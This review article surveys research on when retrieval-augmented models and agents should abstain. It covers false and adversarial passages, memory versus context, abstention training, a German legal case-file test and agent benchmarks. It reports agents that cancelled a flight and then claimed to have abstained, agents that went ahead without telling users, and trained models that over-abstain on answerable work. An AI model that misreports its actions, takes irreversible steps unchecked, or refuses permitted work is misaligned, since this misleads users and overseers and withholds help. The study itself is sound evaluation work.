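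Conflicts are easier to detect when the context contains both versions. In another part of the benchmark, the context combined the original passage with an edited one that gave a different answer, and the prompt told the model to reply "conflict" if the two disagreed. The GPT-4 models averaged 89%, but the small Phi-3 models only 6%. The instruction lowered accuracy on ordinary contexts, from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

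Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, found much poorer conflict detection when they added one false passage to several retrieved ones. GPT-4o-mini reported only 12% of the conflicts on Natural Questions. When the prompt didn't mention conflicts, adding the false passage left 75% of the model's correct answers unchanged, and the model switched to the false passage's answer in 16% of cases. One contradiction among six passages is probably harder to find than one between two versions of the same text side by side, though the models and questions also differ.

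The same study combined missing evidence with adversarial passages, which answer a similar question instead of giving a false answer to the original one. For "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?", a language model wrote a passage about Jesse Douglas winning the first Fields Medal. Such a passage is a fairer test of abstention than a falsified fact because a careful reader can dismiss it.

Park and Lee took the questions that each model had handled correctly, by answering or by replying "unanswerable", and added one passage. The table shows how often each model's reply stayed correct on Natural Questions.

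| Model | Answerable, random passage | Answerable, adversarial passage | Unanswerable, random passage | Unanswerable, adversarial passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 89% | 75% | 49% |
| Gemma 7B | 91% | 79% | 94% | 83% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 97% | 91% | 88% | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 91% | 93% | 85% |

Added passages generally overturned correct abstentions more often than correct answers. Mistral lost a quarter of its correct abstentions when the added passage was random and half when it was adversarial. Park and Lee report that adversarial passages did more harm on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones for every model, but Gemma's results in the table contradict this. The percentages also exclude unanswerable questions that the models failed to recognise in the first place. GPT-4o-mini recognised only 44% of the unanswerable questions before a passage was added.

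The models in these two earlier studies date from 2024 or before, and those in GRAB-RAG have at most 8 billion parameters. The results therefore don't establish how often a large 2026 model would follow a false passage. Its larger memory should help with public facts, but not with the private contract.

### Should a model answer from memory?

Memory also matters when the context is true but incomplete. Parcalabescu's strict rule and Joren and colleagues' looser rule differ in only one of the four possible cases.

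| Context settles the question | Memory holds the answer | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Answer | Answer |
| Yes | No | Answer | Answer |
| No | Yes | Abstain | Answer from memory |
| No | No | Abstain | Abstain |

The strict rule suits contracts, patient records and company policies, where the user wants to know what a particular document says and may have to show where the answer came from. It also protects against outdated memory.

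The looser rule, under which a model should abstain only when neither the retrieved text nor its memory supports an answer, suits general assistants that answer questions about public facts. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) defend this rule in *DeclineCraft*. They tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. The retriever could search wiki pages from before April 2025, and the 300 unanswerable questions concerned features documented later. A prompt from earlier work that allowed answers only from the context made models decline many of the 700 answerable questions.

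Their results also show a danger in relying on memory. Asked about the game's new copper horse armour, one model replied that no such item existed, so it would give no protection. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and count it as an error, because failing to find the item in the sources doesn't show that it doesn't exist. In 8 of 13 models, turning on step-by-step reasoning without retrieval lowered correct abstention, by 14 points on average, and most of the lost abstentions became premise denials. In the contract case, a model would make the same error if a buyer asked about an amendment signed last week and it told them there was no amendment.

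Retrieved text isn't always a better source than the model's memory, even for public facts. *TrustMargin* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions from two datasets, once from memory and once with twenty retrieved passages. Retrieval helped on one dataset but hurt on the other, and the average F1 was 37.3 from memory and 36.3 with passages.

Their method chooses between the two finished answers. Let D be the answer from memory, R the answer with passages, q the question and P the passages. If ℓ(y | x) is the model's average log-probability per token for answer y given x, the method computes

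M = [ℓ(R | q) − ℓ(D | q)] + 0.5 · [Δ(R) − Δ(D)], where Δ(y) = ℓ(y | q, P) − ℓ(y | P).

The first bracket is low when R is implausible given the model's memory. Δ measures how much the question adds to an answer's probability once the model has the passages, so it is small for a name that is merely prominent in them. The system picks R if M is above −1.5 and D otherwise. This raised the average F1 to 42.6. But the method cannot abstain, so it still returns one of the two answers when both are wrong.

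Many questions need both the document and the model's memory. To decide whether a notice was given on time, a model may use general knowledge about which days count as working days, but it has to take the deadline from the contract. Developers can therefore apply the strict rule to particular facts instead of whole questions. Another compromise is to let the model answer from memory if it marks the answer as unsupported by the document, as GRACE does.

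### Training a model to choose between context, memory and abstention

Two methods from 2025 train a model on all four cases in the table, with targets that follow the looser rule. To build such a training set, developers first have to find out which questions the model can answer from memory. *UniKnow* (2025) does this by asking the model each question without a context. It then trains the model to follow a relevant context, to fall back on memory when the context is irrelevant, and to abstain when neither helps.

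The evaluation counts a reply as an abstention if it contains a listed expression, such as "unknown" or "not sure". The list also includes "debate" and "irrelevant", so an ordinary answer about a presidential debate could count as an abstention.

*Divide-Then-Align* (2025) uses supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. The table below gives its ablations, which show what each part contributes. A question is answerable if the answer is in the passages or the model's memory. The first column counts both right answers and correct abstentions.

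| Version | Right replies, all questions | Right answers, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Share of abstentions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.1% | 63.7% | 65.0% | 61.7% |
| Supervised stage only | 52.4% | 38.8% | 78.6% | 43.1% |
| Preference stage only | 37.1% | 54.6% | 3.5% | 76.6% |
| No unanswerable examples | 48.2% | 73.3% | 0% | – |
| Targets based on passages only | 58.9% | 49.4% | 77.3% | 54.7% |
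| Targets based on memory only | 45.8% | 32.6% | 71.1% | 49.0% |

The supervised stage taught the model to abstain, but far too often, and the preference stage corrected much of this. Preference training alone produced almost no abstentions. The model never abstained when trained without unanswerable examples, which agrees with the other fine-tuning experiments. Learning to abstain also lowered accuracy on answerable questions by nearly ten points compared with the version that always answered.

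Setting the targets from both the passages and the model's memory worked better than using either alone. But the comparison favours the full method, because an abstention counts as wrong whenever the model's memory holds the answer. Under the strict rule, some of the passages-only version's extra abstentions would be correct. Even by its own standard, the full method answered 35% of the questions on which it should have abstained, and 38% of its abstentions were mistaken.

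### Which training methods address false evidence

Learning to choose between sources doesn't by itself protect a model from false ones. *UniKnow* assumes that the context is true and trains the model to follow it even when memory disagrees. With the twenty-day contract, the trained model should answer that the notice is in time. The other methods differ in how much they help:

| Training | Behaviour it encourages when evidence is false |
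|---|---|
| Merlin-Arthur training, GRACE, Judge-Then-Solve, Divide and Cooperate | No specific defence: these methods train on missing evidence or distractors |
| Regime Boundary Alignment | Keep the supported answer when a distractor conflicts with it |
| ATM | Answer correctly although another model has fabricated some of the documents |
| TruthRL | Avoid wrong answers whatever their cause, provided that the training contexts include false evidence |

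Neither definition of soundness in Merlin-Arthur training would expose the problem, because Morgana only hides text. Regime Boundary Alignment and ATM train a model to rely on memory or on true evidence that is still available, but they give it no way to detect a lone false clause about a private fact. TruthRL's reward compares each answer with the answer key, so it could penalise a model for believing a false passage. But if false and genuine contracts look the same, the model can only learn how often such clauses are false and abstain more or less often on all of them.

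A developer could instead train the model on contexts that contain both versions of a contract and their dates. The target reply would give the ten-day deadline if the dates show that the twenty-day version has expired, and report the conflict if the dates don't show this. When the retriever returns only one version, the system has to look for another. Setiawan suggests checking whether the retrieved passages agree or running a second, independent search, but tested neither method.

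## Whether trained abstention carries over to new tasks and real documents

Most of the tests so far used insufficient contexts built the same way as the training examples, so a model can pass by recognizing what a damaged context looks like, without checking whether the evidence is there. Two earlier results show how narrowly models can learn to abstain. A model trained on random passages abstained on other random passages but almost never on related ones. Another abstained when retrieval failed completely but answered most questions when one supporting document remained.

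To rule out damage-spotting, a test should change three things between training and testing:

- **The domain**, for example from Wikipedia questions to contracts.
- **The way the evidence goes missing.** If training deleted sentences, the test should include documents that never contained the fact.
- **The form of the task**, for example from a short answer to a legal verdict, a question in several parts, or an action.

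The test also needs two controls. One is the same model trained on the same data without the abstention method, since a good score may come from the original model rather than the method. The other is a set of questions that the context answers, to check for over-abstention.

### One pipeline's case file

Aleph Alpha's August 2026 test on German environmental and administrative law comes closest to showing whether trained abstention carries over to new tasks and real documents. Parcalabescu describes it in the article on Merlin-Arthur training. The documents come from the approval file for a hydrogen pipeline near Lingen and include applications, environmental reports and compensation plans. For each of the 100 items, the model receives one condition of a legal rule and 20,000 to 30,000 or more characters from the file, and must say whether the project meets the condition. It must reply "True",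 "False" or, if the information is insufficient or it is in doubt, "Reject". The file contains enough information to answer 78 of the items.

Aleph Alpha trained an internal model with 30 billion parameters, using the reinforcement learning form of Merlin-Arthur training. The training data did not include this task, and Parcalabescu describes it only as very different. A second version of the model received standard training on the same data. Four commercial models answered the same prompts with reasoning effort set to high.

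| System | Open items recognised, out of 22 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B model, Merlin-Arthur training | 20 | 91% | 72–97% |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 each | 73% | 52–87% |
| 30B model, standard training | 11 | 50% | 31–69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 | 27% | 13–48% |

Nobody deleted anything to create the 22 open items. In Parcalabescu's worked example, the question is whether the project qualifies for an exemption from nature-protection bans. The developer must have applied for the exemption, and it must be necessary either for reasons of overriding public interest or to avoid unreasonable hardship. A sentence in the file cites the overriding public interest in hydrogen pipelines, but in support of a different request. The file doesn't say that this exemption is necessary, and it doesn't mention hardship. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Opus 5 and the version with standard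 training all replied that the project met the condition. The sentence misled them just as the rule about writing misleads a model in the supplier contract.

The text is undamaged, so spotting damage can't explain the trained model's score. The domain and task format also appear to be new to the model, although this is hard to judge without knowing more about the training data.

#### What 22 items can establish

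The intervals in the table use Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual one for small samples. If a model recognises a share p of n items, the limits are

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95%. For 20 out of 22, this gives 0.848 ± 0.126, or 72% to 97%. The trained model may therefore miss anywhere from one in forty such items to more than one in four.

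The two 30B versions answered the same questions, so comparing them item by item is more informative. This comparison uses only the items on which one version succeeded and the other failed. Because the Merlin-Arthur version missed just two items in all, there are between 9 and 13 of these, and it succeeded on at least 9 of them. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to succeed on any such item, and a gap this large would occur in 0.4% to 2.2% of tests. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference between 20 and 11.

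The same calculation for 20 against 16 gives 13% to 29%. The test doesn't show that the trained model recognises open items better than GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 or Opus 4.8.

These calculations treat the items as independent, but all 100 concern one project. A model that misreads one environmental report could get several items wrong. The uncertainty about how the model would do on another case file is therefore larger than calculated, and a single file isn't enough to estimate it.

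#### How cautious the trained model became

Over all 100 items, the trained model gave 5 incorrect "True" or "False" verdicts and Opus 4.8 gave 15. Abstaining on a settled item doesn't count as an incorrect verdict, so the trained model's low count may partly reflect over-abstention.

Parcalabescu doesn't give an over-abstention rate in the text, but the other figures are enough to work out a minimum. Opus 4.8 gave 15 wrong verdicts, so it got at most 85 of the 100 items right. Parcalabescu describes it as the most accurate system overall, so the trained model can't have done better. The trained model gave 5 wrong verdicts, so it must have abstained on at least 10 of the 78 settled items, or about 13%.

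That may be a good trade-off for a law firm, unless the true figure is much higher than the 13% minimum, which is far below the 91% on open items. But part of the gain over standard training could come from greater caution. Checking how much requires the over-abstention rates of both versions, which anyone can calculate because Aleph Alpha has published every input and output.

In the worked example, the trained model correctly replied "Reject", but its reason is also questionable. Its explanation was that the file did not mention anyone applying for or receiving an exemption. According to Parcalabescu's analysis, the file does include a request for one for a landscape-protection area, and the missing evidence concerns the two grounds, so the model's explanation missed the main gap.

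The test has other limits. The method's developer ran it, and each system answered each item only once. The trained model is unreleased, so outsiders can check the outputs but can't run the model on a second case file. As with the HotpotQA result, the comparison with standard training also doesn't show how much Morgana adds.

### Questions that the context answers only in part

In the law test, each item gets a single verdict, but users often ask several questions at once, and the context may answer only some of them. A buyer might ask whether the notice was given on time, whether it was in the right form, and who pays to return the goods. If the context contains only the rule about writing, the best reply answers the second question and abstains on the other two.

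Mohammadi (2026) scored the parts of such questions separately in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*. The test has five three-part questions on subjects such as visas and university admission. Each appears with six versions of the reference material: three that cover one part, two that cover two, and one that covers all three. Many of the incomplete versions invite a false inference. For example, one says that a visa applicant must pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to healthcare, but it doesn't say what the payment buys, so a reader could wrongly conclude that healthcare is free once the surcharge is paid.

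Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each of the 30 cases five times, first with a prompt that supplied the material, then with an added instruction to answer only from that material and say which parts it didn't cover.

| Result | Haiku 4.5, no instruction | Haiku 4.5, instruction | Llama 3.1, no instruction | Llama 3.1, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim on an uncovered part | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
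| Covered part answered, but with an unsupported claim added | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered part left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The instruction removed nearly all of the gap-filling, though it made the weaker model over-abstain slightly more. Most of the remaining errors overstated how definite the material was. For example, when the material said that most programmes require a test score of 6.5, a model replied that the required score was 6.5. Abstaining on the missing parts doesn't prevent this error, because it occurs in parts that the model is right to answer.

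This is a pilot with 30 cases by one author, and neither model was trained with any of the methods described earlier. Those methods mostly teach a model to either answer or abstain on the whole question. A model that has learned to reply "Insufficient information" whenever something is missing might therefore withhold the part of the answer about the form of the notice, even though the contract settles it, but nobody has tested whether this happens.

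Mohammadi also gives a reason to be wary of single runs, such as those in the law test. In earlier trials at temperature 0, a setting meant to make replies repeatable, one case produced the same verdicts in nine of ten runs on one day and the opposite answer in all three runs six days later.

### Documents with hidden or corrupted pages

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) varied how the evidence went missing. Their benchmark, MM-AQA, has 2,079 questions about images, 1,526 of them about multi-page documents. They made 689 of these unanswerable, for instance by hiding half the pages with the evidence and cropping the rest, blurring a chart, changing numbers, or merging table columns. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open Qwen 2.5 32B, all of which can read images, without fine-tuning any of them.

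The next table shows how often Sonnet 4.5 abstained on the unanswerable document questions. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step and stressed the consequences of a wrong answer.

| Change | Questions | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence hidden, masked or blurred | 354 | 86.4% |
| Numbers or tables corrupted | 196 | 71.4% |
| Question moved outside what the document covers | 54 | 64.8% |
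| Contradictory note added, original evidence intact | 85 | 37.6% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when the gap is obvious and otherwise try to reconstruct an answer. The figures fit this, although the last two groups are small. They also fit a less favorable explanation, that the model reacts to visible damage. A model can tell from a black rectangle over a table that something is missing before it has worked out what the question needs. Even the corrupted pages often also had random words erased, which makes the damage easier to see.

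In MM-AQA, the damage is paired with the unanswerable questions, so a model that abstains whenever pages look damaged would earn credit without checking the evidence. A better control would hide pages that are irrelevant to the question and check that the model still answers. *SELD* does this for text by deleting an unrelated sentence of the same length.

The quality check may also inflate the scores. Two models examined each altered question, and if both answered it with a justification, the researchers changed it again or discarded it. This removes questions that are still answerable, but it can also remove unanswerable ones whose gaps models fail to notice.

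The prompt also had a large effect here. With standard instructions, Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 17% of the unanswerable document questions, GPT-5 on 2% and Qwen on 4%. The sterner prompt raised these rates to 71%, 54% and 38%, while accuracy on the answerable questions changed by less than three points. Adding a second agent to verify the answer raised Sonnet 4.5's abstention to 94% but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 65% to 45%.

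Madhusudhan and colleagues infer that good abstention requires training rather than better prompts or more agents. Their results show that prompts and verifiers leave many errors, but they didn't include a trained model in the comparison, so they can't show that training would remove those errors.

### Agents that should not act

An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, can do harm by acting before it says anything. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 existing models, without training them to abstain, on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The two versions in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should act on one and abstain on the other. In one pair, the first version asks the agent to find the boarding-pass email for booking STN-48291 and save the ticket. The second leaves out the booking number, and the inbox contains several plausible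 emails, so the agent should abstain.

The benchmark covers eight reasons to abstain, including some unrelated to missing evidence, such as an instruction to delete every file in a folder. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, as in MuSiQue's scoring.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 59.5% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 second with 59.4%, and GPT-4o last with 33.0%. The 17 models averaged 80.6% on tasks where the agent should act and 59.1% on tasks where it should abstain. They averaged 51% of pairs when a detail such as a booking number was missing. They did best when no available tool could do the job (67%) and worst when sources contradicted each other (28%).

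Liu and colleagues also recorded what the agents did on the tasks that called for abstention:

- In 59.9% of runs, the agent abstained and said so.
- In 17.8%, it took no harmful action but didn't tell the user about the problem.
- In 19.7%, it went ahead as if nothing were wrong.
- In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have abstained. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory.

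A right-sounding reply is therefore not enough if the agent didn't check before its first irreversible step, and a question-answering test can't measure whether it did. In 74% of the failures where the problem appeared only during the task, the agent had already received the relevant tool result and carried on. Liu and colleagues ran each task once, and their 95% intervals are about 5.5 points either way, so the ranking of models with similar scores is uncertain.

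#### Adapting the software around the model

*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether improvements in agents' abstention carry over to new domains. The method changed the harness, which is the software around the model, including its prompts, memory, tools and control logic, but not the model's weights. Another model analysed the agent's failures on matched pairs of feasible and infeasible tasks, and these failures guided both the next change to the harness and the next batch of tasks. This resembles Merlin-Arthur training, which also adapts the training material to the current model's mistakes.

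They developed the harness with GPT-5.6 Luna on 50 pairs and tested it on 60 pairs from other domains.

| Version | Abstained, infeasible | Completed, feasible | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 61.7% | 68.3% | 48.3% |
| Original harness with an instruction to abstain | 68.3% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| Harness adapted on the first 20 pairs only | 76.7% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| New tasks based on the original harness's failures | 78.3% | 75.0% | 73.3% |
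| New tasks based on the current harness's failures | 83.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% |

The instruction made the agent more cautious on both kinds of task, whereas the adapted harnesses improved its performance on both. Without further changes, the last harness also raised abstention in 19 other models by an average of 15.3 points. Abstention rose from 81.7% to 91.7% for GPT-6 Astra and from 60.0% to 76.7% for Claude Opus 5. However, the median increase in token use was more than threefold across the 14 models that Luo and colleagues priced.

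This is good evidence that abstention carries over to a new domain. It is weaker evidence that abstention carries over when the supporting information goes missing in a different way, because the same procedure produced the training and test tasks, although the researchers revised the test tasks by hand. Following the current harness gave the best abstention rate, but the version that used only the original failures got two more of the 60 pairs fully right, so the advantage of following the current harness is unclear. No weights changed, so the result doesn't show that a fine-tuned model's abstention would carry over in the same way.

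### When the judging model changes the result

The law test requires one of three fixed replies, so a program can score it. Free-form replies usually need another model as judge, and Mohammadi's test shows how much the scores can depend on which model judges. Haiku 4.5 first judged all the replies, including its own, and then the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same replies.

| Covered parts with an unsupported claim added | Haiku 4.5 as judge | Sonnet 5.5 as judge |
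|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, no instruction | 25% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no instruction | 26% | 41% |
| Haiku 4.5, instruction | 2% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1, instruction | 8% | 19% |

With Haiku 4.5 as judge and no instruction, the share of parts handled correctly was 10 percentage points higher for Haiku than for Llama 3.1 (95% interval, 1 to 19). With Sonnet 5.5 as judge, Haiku was 2 points behind (−11 to 8), so the two models were no longer clearly different. Haiku may favour its own replies, but it was also lenient towards Llama's. The main finding held when the judge changed, as unsupported claims on uncovered parts stayed at or below 9% with the instruction.

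Human labels don't settle the finer question of whether an answer went slightly beyond its evidence. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22. Most disagreements were over whether an answer had added or strengthened a claim, and on rereading, some of the errors were Mohammadi's own. In an earlier round, whose rules didn't yet ask about added claims, Mohammadi and Haiku had agreed on 28 of 30. Judges are thus fairly reliable about whether a model answered at all, but much less reliable on the finer question.

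RAGAS faithfulness, a common automatic score, can penalise abstention. It measures the share of a reply's statements that the context supports, and it counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported because the context doesn't state it. All 20 hand-labelled replies scored below the maximum, including the five that Mohammadi considered free of unsupported claims. Using this score as a training reward would teach the model not to abstain.

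In AgentAbstain, a program checks the record of tool calls, and GPT-5.4 judges the final message. On tasks with an irreversible action, the agent must pass both checks, a requirement that caught 98 of the 115 runs in which an agent acted and then claimed to have abstained. Liu and colleagues report high agreement among GPT-5.4, human annotators and judges from two other developers. But GPT-5.4's prompt also states whether the agent was supposed to act or abstain, with a warning that this hint may be unreliable. If the hint biases GPT-5.4's verdicts, agents' scores would be too high, and comparing verdicts with and without the hint would show by how much.
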